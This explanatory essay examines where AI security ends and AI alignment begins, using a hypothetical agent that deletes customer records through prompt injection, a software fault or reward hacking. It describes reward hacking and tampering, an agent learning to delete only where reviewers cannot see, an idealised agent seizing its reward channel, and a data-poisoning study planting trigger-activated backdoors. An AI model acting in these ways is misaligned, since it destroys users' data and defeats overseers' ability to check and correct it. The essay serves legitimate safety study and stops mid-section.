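# AI security and AI alignment: where the boundary lies, and whether security practice catches harmful behaviour that training misses

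## What AI security and AI alignment each guard against

AI security protects an AI system, its data and its surroundings from deliberate attack. AI alignment means that an AI system pursues the objectives its developers or users intend, and the term also covers research towards that goal. Security specialists mostly study what an outsider could do to a system, while alignment researchers mostly study how training leads it to behave when nobody interferes. The two communities developed largely apart, but their work now overlaps on AI agents, which combine a language model with software tools so that the model can run code, send messages or change files and databases. When an agent does damage, it is often unclear at first which community has the relevant expertise.

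### How training shapes behaviour

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it to answer questions and carry out tasks. Much of that adjustment uses reinforcement learning, which changes a model's behaviour so that it earns higher scores. The scores come from a reward function, which can be a rule, a program or another model. For some tasks, such as arithmetic, a short program can check whether the answer is correct. Nobody knows how to write such a program for most of what people want from an assistant, so developers learn the reward function from human judgements.

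*Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) describes this procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in four steps. People write good responses to a set of prompts. Developers train the language model to imitate those responses. People then rank several responses to each prompt, and developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people prefer. Finally, the language model responds to new prompts, the reward model scores each response, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

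In the last step, the reward model scores new answers without human involvement, generalising from the ones people compared earlier. Its score only approximates what the developers want, and training pushes the model being trained towards whatever scores highly. Sometimes that model finds a way to score highly that the designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper on machine learning (ML) by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, describes an agent trained on a boat-racing game. It earned a high score without finishing the race, by driving the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. Nobody had tampered with the game, and the agent did what its score rewarded.

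### What security engineers protect

A security engineer starts from a threat model, which describes who or what may cause harm and what abilities and access they have. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) describes a security problem as a combination of an asset, an adversary who acts on purpose, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit. The asset might be the training data, the computers, the function the system performs, or the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces.

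Engineers usually describe security goals as confidentiality, integrity and availability. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, define all three for AI systems. Confidentiality means restricted information does not reach people or processes without permission. Availability means authorised users can access the system and its resources when they need them. Integrity means the system performs its intended function free from unauthorised manipulation, and nobody alters its data without authorisation. They add that when an AI system oversees other systems, such as an external database, the integrity of the data in those systems also matters.

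These definitions rely heavily on permission, a test that suits outside threats but is awkward to apply when whatever causes the harm already has authorized access.

### One deletion with three possible causes

Suppose a company assigns an agent to maintain its customer database and lets it edit and delete records. One morning, several thousand records are missing.

In the first version of the story, an attacker wrote a support request that contained an instruction to delete the records. The agent read the request as part of its work and followed the instruction as if it had come from the company. Security specialists call this attack prompt injection and would readily treat it as a security problem. The database is the asset, the writer of the request is the adversary, and the vulnerability is the agent's failure to separate the text it processes from the instructions it should follow.

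In the second version there is no attacker, and the model chose a sensible action. It tried to remove duplicate entries, but a bug in the software between the model and the database dropped a condition from the command, so the command removed far more than the duplicates. Khlaaf (2023) gives the engineering terms in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*: a programmer's slip is an error, its manifestation in the software is a fault, and the system's inability to do its job within its limits is a failure. Such a bug is an ordinary safety engineering problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda for artificial general intelligence, puts mistakes in a separate class because, without an adversary, standard practices such as testing can reduce the risk drastically.

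In the third version, the software works and nobody has attacked anything. During training, the reward function counted the records with missing fields and gave higher scores for lower counts. An agent can lower the count by finding the missing information, but deleting the incomplete records is quicker. Deletion scored well, so reinforcement learning made it more frequent, and the agent kept deleting records after the company deployed it. Alignment researchers would call this reward hacking.

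The database looks much the same in all three versions, and a backup restores it equally well, but preventing a repeat requires a different fix each time. In the first version, the company has to stop the agent from obeying text that arrives with the data. In the second, a programmer fixes one command. Neither fix helps in the third, where the agent will keep deleting incomplete records unless someone changes what training rewarded or removes its ability to delete.

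### Where four works draw the line

Lin and colleagues sort harms by intent. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks. They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and Bob recomputes it to see whether the two match. This works against noise, but an attacker, Eve, can change the message and attach a new checksum. Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to guard against Eve. Sorting harms by intent is appealing because it helps engineers choose the right kind of defence.

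Qi and colleagues use "safety" for the harm a system does to the world around it and "security" for the harm that malicious outsiders do to the system. One event can involve both, as when an attacker breaks a system's integrity and the system then injures somebody. They also note that safety work usually tries to minimise the average loss over the situations a system is likely to meet, while security work tries to minimise the largest loss an opponent can cause. These two losses can differ enormously, because an accident might trigger a given failure once in a million uses, whereas an attacker who controls the route to that failure can trigger it every time.

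Qi and colleagues therefore ask for a single risk process that names both kinds of objective, because work on one does not automatically cover the other. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, already had a risk-management framework for medical devices, but in 2014 it had to issue separate guidance so that manufacturers would consider cybersecurity. In the technical report for one 2023 large language model, Qi and colleagues counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", none of the five about AI security. The count is weak evidence of what the developer did, but it fits their complaint that people do not always mean the same thing by "safety".

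In earlier work, Hendrycks and colleagues group nearly everything under ML safety and divide it by task. Robustness means withstanding unusual events and attackers, and monitoring means detecting malicious use and unexpected behaviour. Alignment concerns the objectives themselves, and external safety covers the surroundings in which people run these systems, including their cybersecurity. They list reward hacking, which they call proxy gaming, under alignment but look to robustness and monitoring for remedies. If one neural network computes the score and another learns to maximise it, training pushes the second to find the first one's errors, much as an attacker would. Average-case reasoning is therefore a poor fit for the third version of the story, because a loophole that random behaviour would hit very rarely can become the agent's normal way of working once training has found and rewarded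 it.

Khlaaf objects to treating alignment as a form of safety. In her view, specifying what a system should do to satisfy the people who commissioned it is writing a system requirement, whereas safety in the engineering sense concerns the harm the system may do to others even while it meets that requirement. Her example is an automated car. The system requirement is that the car takes the appropriate lane before a turn. The safety requirement is that it does not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. The same distinction applies to the deleted records. If the company had wanted to get rid of certain customers' complaints and the agent had erased them, the agent would have been aligned with the company, but the customers would still have lost their records.

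Her distinction helps guard against the idea that a system is safe because it does what its maker wants. It is harder to apply to the third version. An engineer can write down a requirement and check it, but Khlaaf observes that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns, not what it will learn. It did not occur to anyone that the agent might delete incomplete records, so the company never wrote a requirement forbidding it.

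None of the four works discusses the deleted records, so the placings below are inferences from their definitions.

| | Attacker's text | Software fault | Deletion raised the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Security | Safety | Safety |
| Qi and colleagues | Security, with a safety harm as the consequence | Safety | Safety, under alignment |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Robustness | No heading of its own | Alignment |
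| Khlaaf | Threat, which is one type of hazard | Failure that creates a hazard | Unmet system requirement, and separately a hazard |

### A system that works against its overseers

Extending the story complicates the third column. Suppose the company restores its records and retrains the agent with a penalty whenever a reviewer notices a deletion. The agent can avoid the penalty either by deleting nothing or by deleting only where reviewers do not notice. If training produces the second behaviour, the agent defeats the people who check it, even though there is still no human attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2021 that training may inadvertently give advanced agents an incentive to deceive, without any malice, because deception can raise the human approval that the score measures.

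The intent test works poorly for the retrained agent. Lin and colleagues list hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders as adversaries, and they put misaligned objectives under safety, alongside software bugs. By that rule the agent is a safety problem. But they introduced the rule to help engineers choose tools, and they intend safety tools for settings without an adversary. A checksum is adequate against noise because noise does not respond to checksums, whereas the retrained agent's behaviour has responded to the reviewers. Lin and colleagues have not overlooked the danger, since they include reliable oversight and control among the concerns of safety, but their definitions don't make clear which tools to use against it.

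An engineer probably does not need to answer the hard philosophical question of whether the agent itself has intentions, even if answering it might rescue the test. Behaviour that adapts to a defence undermines it, and reinforcement learning can produce such behaviour whether or not anyone would call it intentional. Qi and colleagues do not resolve the matter. They concede a grey area between adversarial and non-adversarial use, but they have in mind curious users who provoke a chatbot for fun. They place the agent that learns to prevent its own shutdown under safety, among risks that they regarded in 2024 as speculative.

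Some newer documents classify risks by their effect instead. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) names three kinds of security risk that arise from the models inside agents. One is attacks through hostile data, and another is models with deliberately planted backdoors. The third is models that nobody has compromised but that may still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability, for instance by gaming their specifications or pursuing misaligned objectives. The third version of the deleted records fits this description almost exactly. The notice requests comments and is not binding, so it shows little more than how one standards body frames the subject. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide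 agreement among respondents that established cybersecurity principles remain relevant to agents but will need adaptation.

Security practice already treats harm by someone with legitimate access as insider risk. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending this category to AI models in government and other high-stakes work. Official US definitions of insider risk require authorised access and damaging action. They cover damage done "wittingly or unwittingly", so malice is unnecessary. An AI agent that does damage by deleting records it has permission to delete would meet both requirements. However, most existing rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so programmes that apply them may overlook a model with the same access. Pistillo and colleagues caution that misaligned behaviour in a controlled adversarial test does not necessarily mean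 that a model will act the same way in deployment.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agentic insider threat" for an agent that learned the wrong goal in training, behaves correctly in tests and misbehaves only once deployed. It concludes that no evaluation before deployment can detect such an agent. This is true by definition, because the survey's definition includes passing the evaluation. How many real agents fit the definition is an empirical question.

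### Two ways for harm to go unpenalised

People disagree about whether alignment and security are ultimately the same problem, but a company whose AI agent has access to its database cannot wait for them to settle it. The company needs to know whether security practices catch harmful behaviour that a reward function did not penalise. These practices are red-teaming, which deliberately searches for inputs or situations in which a system fails; audits, which investigate a trained model for objectives or behaviours its developers did not intend; monitors, which examine a system's actions or reasoning while it runs; and limits on what the system can reach.

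Whether more reviewers would help depends on why the harm escaped the penalty. The staff may have read only a few hundred of the agent's vast number of practice runs, and the agent deleted nothing in those. Or a reviewer may have seen a table with no missing fields and approved the work without recognising that the deletion was harmful. The reasons that Spelda and Stritecky give for gaps in human feedback include both too little inspection and failure to recognise harm. A general-purpose model can do so many things that no set of examples covers every harmful one, and people also express confused or mistaken preferences because the comparison in front of them is hard. More reviewers would help the company with the runs that nobody read, but they would still approve harmful deletions if they were no better at recognising them than the first reviewer was.

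## Whether every alignment problem is a security problem

In a 2016 blog post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that security problems and "control" problems are basically the same, though he had previously thought them largely unrelated. If he was right, the company with the missing customer records could hand its agent over to the security team and would not need a separate discipline to deal with the effects of the agent's training.

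Today AI control refers to measures meant to prevent harm even if a system's objectives are wrong. According to CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, alignment tries to prevent a system's preferences from diverging from people's, and control deals with the consequences if they diverge anyway. But in 2016 Christiano used "control" for the general problem of AI systems whose preferences may differ from their operators'. This is roughly what people now call alignment, though his term was slightly wider. In 2018 he described alignment as one way to address the control problem, by avoiding the divergence altogether instead of putting the system in a secure box. Building a secure box is plainly security work, but his claim is more interesting because it covers the system's objectives too.

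He also wanted researchers to discuss these problems in security terms, because security sounds less exotic. He denied that this was a trick, since he expected the technical difficulties to appear first in a security setting.

### Whether attackers find the failures first

Christiano reasoned that adversaries deliberately create hard situations. A flawed system may run for years without meeting the circumstances that make it fail, but someone who profits from the failure will look for them. Attacks would therefore give developers early examples of alignment failures to study.

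The argument works well for rare failures because, as Qi and colleagues noted, an attacker can deliberately trigger failures that very rarely happen by accident. If the company's agent deleted a record only when two particular fields were blank and the customer's name contained an unusual character, the security team would probably learn of the flaw when a fraudster used it to try to erase a debt.

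With reward hacking, however, ordinary use may easily cause harm before an attacker does. The agent that learned to delete incomplete records for a higher score deletes all of them, so it will probably do damage on its first day without a fraudster's involvement. An attacker would trigger the flaw first only if ordinary use seldom did, and training has made this behaviour routine.

Frequent failures are less worrying than rare ones only if the people checking can recognise them, because otherwise the failures will go unnoticed.

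### Wei Dai's objection about the judge

Wei Dai, who debated the claim with Christiano, agreed that a security mindset is good to have. But he hoped the analogy was loose enough that AI systems would not have to withstand adversarial inputs, which are inputs someone constructs to make a system fail.

Christiano replied that it makes little sense to demand protection against every conceivable adversary, since a sufficiently powerful one can always break a system's physical security. He would be happy with a defence against adversaries no smarter than the best AI that anyone could build with the available computing resources. In his view, ordinary vulnerabilities are so bad because an attacker can exploit them without being much smarter than the defender.

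Dai did not see how a more realistic adversary made the task easier. He knew of only two ways to secure a computer system. Engineers can prove it secure, or find and fix its vulnerabilities before the adversary finds them. A useful proof would need a formal definition of "not smarter than the best AI", which seemed very hard to write. Searching for vulnerabilities offers no hope against an adversary even slightly smarter than the searchers, because it will be able to find some that they missed.

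Christiano thought adversarial training was the only viable candidate. In his version, a red team searches for inputs that make the system fail catastrophically, filters help screen out bad behaviour, and developers train the system on the failures the red team finds. Dai objected that the abilities of any red team, or set of red teams, limit which classes of flaw it finds. Another AI system built with the same resources but different abilities might find others.

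He also objected that a red team needs a person to distinguish a catastrophe from normal operation, because "security breach" is an intuitive notion that is hard to formalise fully. The red team learns from that person's verdicts, so it will not learn to look for catastrophes that the person cannot recognise. A capable enough AI system will eventually be able to trigger those catastrophes.

This matters more for the equivalence than the point about abilities does, because a stronger red team or a longer search can reach places that a weaker one missed, but neither improves the judge. If he approves tables from which the agent has deleted the awkward records, a better red team will bring him more such tables and he will approve those too. Dai assumed that unrecognisable catastrophes exist and did not estimate how common they are, so the size of the problem remains an empirical question. A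 penetration tester, whose job is to break into computer systems with the owner's permission, rarely has this difficulty, because she and her client can usually tell whether she read a file she had no permission to read. Much of security relies on permissions that somebody has already written down, while alignment often has to start before anyone has written them.

### Making bad inputs exponentially harder to find

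Christiano claimed only to have what he called a plausible approach. In one part of it, developers might give an evaluator an abstract description of a whole group of inputs, instead of a finished input that it might not understand. The evaluator could then work through the description slowly, keeping each step close to what it was trained on. It was an open question whether an evaluator could recognise a subtle catastrophe this way, and Dai said he did not really understand where the work was heading.

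The other part concerns two reasons why a system fails. Some failures happen by chance. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly one time in ten, and three copies answer independently and vote. The majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or about 3 per cent. If three such groups then vote, their majority is wrong about 0.2 per cent of the time. Christiano calls the problem of reducing this kind of error "reliability amplification".

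Voting among identical copies of an agent doesn't help when the input itself causes the failure. In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Christiano imagines a clever argument that persuades a copy of himself to sabotage a joint project. If ten copies hear the same argument, all ten become saboteurs, so the probability of failure is close to 1 for the group, just as it was for each copy. Security amplification is the problem of combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one member, and giving identical copies the same input doesn't solve it.

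He proposed to measure progress by how hard it is to find a bad input. Counting bad inputs would be less informative, because a few may be easy to find while a vast number may be practically impossible to find. The goal is a system that behaves acceptably, with high probability, on inputs from any source that is easy enough to sample from. If each round of amplification multiplies the difficulty of finding a bad input by *k*, then *n* rounds multiply it by *kⁿ*. With *k* = 10, six rounds make the search a million times harder. Between rounds, developers would train a single model to imitate the slow, compute-heavy group, a step called distillation, and would build the next group from copies of that model.

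The arithmetic is attractive, but it holds only if each round can be carried out and most inputs are acceptable at the start. Christiano also conceded that the process will never fix vulnerabilities that learning itself introduces, and that there may be limits to how robust any function of a given learnable kind can be. This concession matters a great deal to anyone worried about reward hacking, because the company's agent learned its habit of deleting records.

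### Failures that no outsider can trigger

Another commenter in the same discussion agreed that many control problems would appear first as security problems and found Christiano's individual examples somewhat compelling, but rejected the generalisation because it assumes that the AI system has no privileged position from which to cause harm.

A system might fail only when its input contains a certain password. An outsider who does not know the password will struggle to trigger the failure. If the password is 20 random lower-case letters, there are 26²⁰, or about 2 × 10²⁸, possibilities, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 600 billion years. The system does not need to search, because whatever makes it respond to the password is already inside it. It may therefore behave perfectly whenever it is attacked without the password and still fail when the password appears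 in its input.

The argument also works without secrecy. The commenter's other example used a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. Because there are more texts than numbers, some texts must share a number, but with a good hash function nobody has the computing power to find two that do. A system that misbehaves when given such a pair has a real flaw, yet even someone who knew exactly what the flaw was could not demonstrate it. The commenter suggested that one might see the AI system as having a privileged position in selecting when it fails.

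The commenter also doubted the argument in cases where a system manipulates its overseer. If AI systems improve gradually, human scammers will try to manipulate the overseer first, and developers can learn from their attempts. But if a system's abilities jump suddenly, the system itself may be the first to attempt manipulation at the new level of skill.

Someone who likes the security framing could accept all of this and treat the AI system as an insider risk. That reply is reasonable, but it gives up the reason Christiano offered, because outsiders' attacks cannot give advance warning of what an insider will do if the insider can do things that outsiders can't.

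### A security mindset without an attacker

Another defence of the analogy does not depend on attackers. In 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the alignment of very capable AI, published *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, a security professional called Coral explains to a philanthropist called Amber why secure software is so much harder to write than software that merely works.

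Coral's example is a program that takes one kilobyte of input, which allows roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them, a fraction of 10⁻²³⁰⁰, make the program misbehave. At a billion random inputs a second, the expected wait for a failure is around 10²²⁹¹ seconds. Random testing would almost certainly never find one of these inputs, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program may still find one.

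Amber concludes that security is hard because the programmer has to outwit an adversary. Coral calls this almost right, but says "the optimization part" is what matters. Any process that systematically selects for unusual states will find ones the designer did not imagine, whether or not it has a mind. This is the best argument for applying security thinking to training, since reinforcement learning selects for whatever scores well.

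The dialogue then distinguishes ordinary paranoia from the security mindset. An ordinary paranoid programmer worries that an attacker will read the file of users' passwords, so she encrypts the file. Then she worries about the key, so she hides it somewhere else. She can continue with seven keys in seven places, but an attacker who can read the disk directly may get all seven the same way. A programmer with the security mindset tries not to assume that nobody can read the file. She stores only a one-way hash of each password. The computer can use the hash to check what a user types but cannot recover the password from it, so reading the file no longer reveals the passwords directly.

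Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to AI. He would rather a developer build a system that suspends itself after a fixed amount of improvement, and waits for a person to approve what has happened, than guess that the system will improve slowly enough for its operators to step in. Safety then doesn't depend on whether the guess is correct. He also prefers lists of permitted methods to lists of forbidden ones, because a forbidden list protects people only against dangers that somebody has thought of.

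*Security Mindset*, an essay that draws lessons for alignment from more than 20 years of software security failures, supports this with the history of cross-site scripting. In this kind of attack, an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in another visitor's browser. Each time programmers blocked one method, an intelligent adversary found another. The industry needed many examples before it understood what a correct fix looked like. According to the essay, alignment researchers probably won't get as many real examples of each kind of failure, which, if true, makes the comparison less reassuring.

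### The rule against facing a superior adversary

*AI safety mindset*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, contrasts the logical structure of bridge-building and computer security. A bridge engineer has to find one design that stands up, whereas a cryptographer has to find one that withstands every attack within the opponent's reach. The failure of all attacks so far is only evidence that the next one will fail too. Alignment has a similar structure even when nobody is attacking, because anyone who claims that a reward function will produce a certain behaviour is also claiming that no other available behaviour scores higher. The company implicitly claimed that filling in blank fields was the best way to reduce their number, and deletion was the counterexample.

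Arbital's central case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which maximises the number that arrives through its reward channel. Hutter imagined that AIXI's creators would control the channel and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could obtain more reward by seizing the channel from them. Arbital stresses that AIXI would then be doing what it is formally specified to do, not malfunctioning. The seizure would be both an attack on the channel's integrity, as a security engineer would recognise, and the result of a badly chosen objective, as an alignment researcher would recognise. No real computer can run AIXI, so the case shows how the two descriptions can coincide but not how often they do.

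Up to this point the two disciplines look very alike. Arbital then separates them with the rule that people should not rely on defeating a superintelligent adversary, and that the first line of defence should be that the system is not an adversary. In Yudkowsky's blunter version, given in a comment under Ben Pace's essay *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019), anyone who builds a powerful adversarial optimiser once AI is generally capable has already lost, so nobody should build one in any context.

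Ordinary security has no real equivalent to this rule. A bank cannot arrange for there to be no burglars, so it buys a better safe. AI developers have some influence over whether their system will work against them, and under the rule, they should use that influence before building defences. Security reasoning therefore supports the conclusion that security should not be the main protection. The rule also limits Christiano's red teams, since it implies that people should avoid a contest between the searchers and an ever more capable system.

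### Whether training thinks back

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that applying the security mindset to training is a category mistake. Others had said that computer security differs from software engineering roughly in whether the system is "thinking back". Pope answered that the principles that govern training do not think back and are not adversaries. He accepted that a misaligned AI system would think back once it existed, and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. But he thought the main research question was how to build a system that does not game its specification in the first place, and that the developer has no opponent while doing so.

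Pope added that the field had made enormous progress on that question, mostly by using large pretrained models. He cited research on the language model RoBERTa. Fine-tuning examples can often fit both a superficial shortcut and a genuine rule of language, and the research found that pretraining made the model more likely to learn the rule. If pretraining generally teaches models to generalise as people would, a developer's imperfect specification may do less harm than the security analogy implies.

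A commenter who disagreed with Pope accepted that training is a neutral search through possible programs for one that performs well on a given set of data, according to a given measure of error. Whether that program is adversarial depends mostly on the choice of data and measure, and the commenter believed that most choices lead to something misaligned. Developers would therefore need the security mindset when they make that choice, before any adversary exists. The two disagree less about the nature of training than about how few choices would produce an aligned program. Neither one example from RoBERTa nor an intuition about most choices can settle that disagreement.

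A comment under *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* gives another reason for scepticism. Machine-learning engineers can double the size of a model or its training data, or swap one model for another, and the system generally still works. A rocket would explode if someone doubled its fuel in flight, and reordering the steps in a password system might destroy its security. The contrast is real, but nobody selected the machine-learning changes for their bad effects, so tolerating them is little evidence that a system would withstand a search for the worst change. Coral's program would also survive a very long series of random inputs.

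More capable systems are also not necessarily harder to break. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, from the research organisation FAR AI, points out that both narrow systems with superhuman skill and more general but less capable language models have proved highly vulnerable to adversarial attack. It concludes that worst-case performance may continue to lag behind average performance. This matters even if Pope's account of training is entirely right, because reward models are machine-learning systems too. Training can find their errors without any thought, much as later models learned to exploit the programs that graded them.

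Pace argues for taking the security side seriously. He observes that in most technology companies, making a system useful and making it secure are separate jobs, and the threat to security comes from outside. In AI, making a system more useful can mean making it a more powerful optimiser, and any part of it that works against its developers gains power as well. Someone who patches each flaw as it appears and then relaxes is assuming that no strong optimiser will look for similar flaws. Pace compares this with Google's search engine. The company began with expertise in networks and had to become expert in security because people kept finding ways to manipulate its rankings.

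Pace illustrates the difference with a prison in which inmates do maintenance work. The staff start watching office block 17, rewarding good work there and punishing any sign of a tunnel. The work in block 17 improves, and the inmates dig in block 18. Better observation has made the inmates more useful without making the prison more secure. Pace thinks partial improvements in understanding AI systems could have the same effect. Developers can read every number in a neural network, but as long as they understand only some of what the numbers do, unwanted processes may persist in the rest.

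The prison analogy illustrates harm that nobody inspected, but it assumes inmates who already want to escape, and Rohin Shah objected to that assumption. He agreed that a powerful adversarial optimiser would make security necessary, but thought developers should not build one. He preferred to make sure that AI systems try to do what people want, so that they never become adversarial. If that proved impossible, developers could keep the systems from becoming too powerful or decline to build them. He thought securing a hostile system far more powerful than its makers should be the last resort. Shah still expected any plan for powerful AI to need some security-like thought, because an ordinary failure could turn into adversarial optimisation and then become hard to correct. He therefore thought developers need very low failure rates before any adversary exists.

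Shah's position is close to Arbital's rule, but his reasoning is different. He assumed that AI would improve continuously, and said that a sudden jump would make him much less optimistic.

### An attacker who plants the unwanted behaviour

The commenter who proposed the password example also wondered whether an attacker could give a system data that would make it fail when it later saw a password, though this seemed hard to engineer. Researchers now call this a backdoor. One way to create one is data poisoning, in which an attacker slips documents into the text that a model learns from. Developers take much of that text from the public web, where an attacker can try to plant documents.

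Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text), that would mean 260 million poisoned tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers need that many. The collaboration included Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

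The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model learned from about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

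Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to train a model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally without it. Gibberish is easy to measure by perplexity, which is higher when the tokens in a text are less probable. The researchers had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of 50 in perplexity as clear degradation.

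The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. In Anthropic's account of the experiment, the smallest model responded latest and least to 250 documents, but with 500 the curves for all four sizes lie close together. The number of documents predicted success much better than their share of the data did.

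Souly and colleagues also ran tests that came closer to the concerns of alignment than making a model write gibberish on cue. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further training on a mixture of ordinary examples, refusals of harmful requests, and poisoned examples that paired a trigger with a harmful answer. The resulting models refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present, so developers who tested them without it would see the behaviour they intended. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their proportion.

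In a separate test, the researchers planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training it on clean text only. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data. They compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which makes a backdoor last.

Anthropic cautions that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for models larger than those in the study, or for more complex behaviour such as writing vulnerable code. Attackers also have to get their documents into the training data, and the backdoor has to survive any later training. These limits matter more to the practical danger than to the question of principle. The experiments still show that a security failure during training can later look like an alignment failure, because an attack can produce a system whose behaviour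 departs from its developers' intentions in a way that ordinary testing may miss.

The training process had no information about why anyone wrote the documents. If 250 web pages had contained the same pattern by accident, perhaps because a software fault printed the same phrase before corrupted text, the model would presumably have learned the same response. A check on where documents come from could exclude the attacker's pages but still let in the accidental ones. Developers who want to exclude both have to examine what a model would learn from the documents.

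The password objection also holds up rather well. Contrary to the commenter's guess, an outsider can plant a trigger, but that doesn't help anyone else find it. Developers who inherit a poisoned model are in the same position as the outsider in the original example, and for some kinds of model there are formal proofs that no efficient test could reveal the backdoor.

### What is left of the equivalence

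Christiano's claim is strongest as advice about how to reason, because average behaviour is a poor guide wherever something searches for exceptions, and training does this as readily as an attacker. His prediction that alignment failures will appear first as attacks is weaker. It applies to rare flaws that outsiders can reach, but fails for flaws that training has made common and for flaws that depend on a position only the system occupies.

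Alignment and security each include problems that the other does not. A thief who copies the weights of a perfectly aligned model creates a serious security problem without changing the model's objectives. Another commenter in the 2016 discussion mentioned the detailed work of finding out what people value, which is part of alignment but not security. The commenter observed that security engineers formulate a few general principles and stop there, so researchers who adopt their way of thinking may neglect this work.

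A reply in the discussion defended Christiano's view, arguing that a gap between a system's values and people's values is most likely to cause trouble in a situation that an adversary has crafted, and that people may not need to specify their values in detail. On this view, the most important requirement is that AI systems act effectively while leaving people in effective control of what the systems do later. A failure to do that, for instance because a system has a bad conception of "effective control", is likely to be a security problem.

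This narrows the task considerably, and it may be the most promising way to keep the equivalence. But somebody still has to define effective control and recognise when people have lost it. The company could tell its security team that the agent must never take decisions about customers away from staff. The team could then search for violations, restrict the agent's permissions and restore the database afterwards. It would also need to know whether a reviewer has actually made a decision if they approve a tidy table without knowing what the agent removed to produce it.

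## How harmful behaviour escapes a reward function

A reviewer who approves a tidy table gives it a high score, even if the agent deleted records to produce it. The true value of the agent's work depends on all its consequences, including the lost records. The measured reward is the number that training uses, so training discourages a harmful behaviour only if the harm lowers that number. Developers usually have to measure a proxy for the true value, something observable that they expect to rise and fall with it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives common examples, such as user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing unit tests (short programs that check other programs) as a proxy for working code.

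### Four routes past the score

Sometimes the rule omits the harm, as when the company's rule had no term for lost records. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a smaller example, in which a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the three rooms equally but rewards the robot only for the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic then outscores one that cleans the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. If the owner had left only the kitchen out of the reward, no higher-scoring plan would have been worse for him. Omissions are roughly safe if everything left out matters less in total than any single thing the rule includes.

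Other rules would penalise the harm if the grader knew about it, but the grader sees only part of what happened. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but fooled the reward model by moving between the object and the camera. The company's reviewer has a similar problem if she sees the finished table but not a list of the records the agent deleted.

An agent can also learn the wrong behaviour when every score in training is correct. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. This earned the same reward as seeking the coin, because the coin was never anywhere else. The company could have the same problem if it trained its agent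 on a test database in which every incomplete record happened to be a duplicate. Deleting incomplete records would be correct every time in training, but the agent could then delete the records of real customers who had left a field blank.

Finally, the system can interfere with the grader. Anthropic uses the term "reward tampering" for cases where a model with access to its own code alters the training process to increase its reward. Skalse and colleagues think the line between tampering and other reward hacking is imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering that affected what the function measures. The distinction is still useful to a security engineer, who can deny an agent write access to its scoring program without having to judge the quality of its work. This restriction doesn't block the other three routes, which don't require access to the program.

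### How much detection honesty needs

Suppose the developers do penalise harmful behaviour whenever they find it. Let *q* be the inspection rate, the share of harmful cases that anyone or anything examines, and *r* the recognition rate, the share of those examined cases that the examiner judges harmful. The share of harmful cases that training penalises is then

*d* = *q* × *r*.

If reviewers examine 40 per cent of the harmful cases and recognise half of what they examine, *d* is 0.2.

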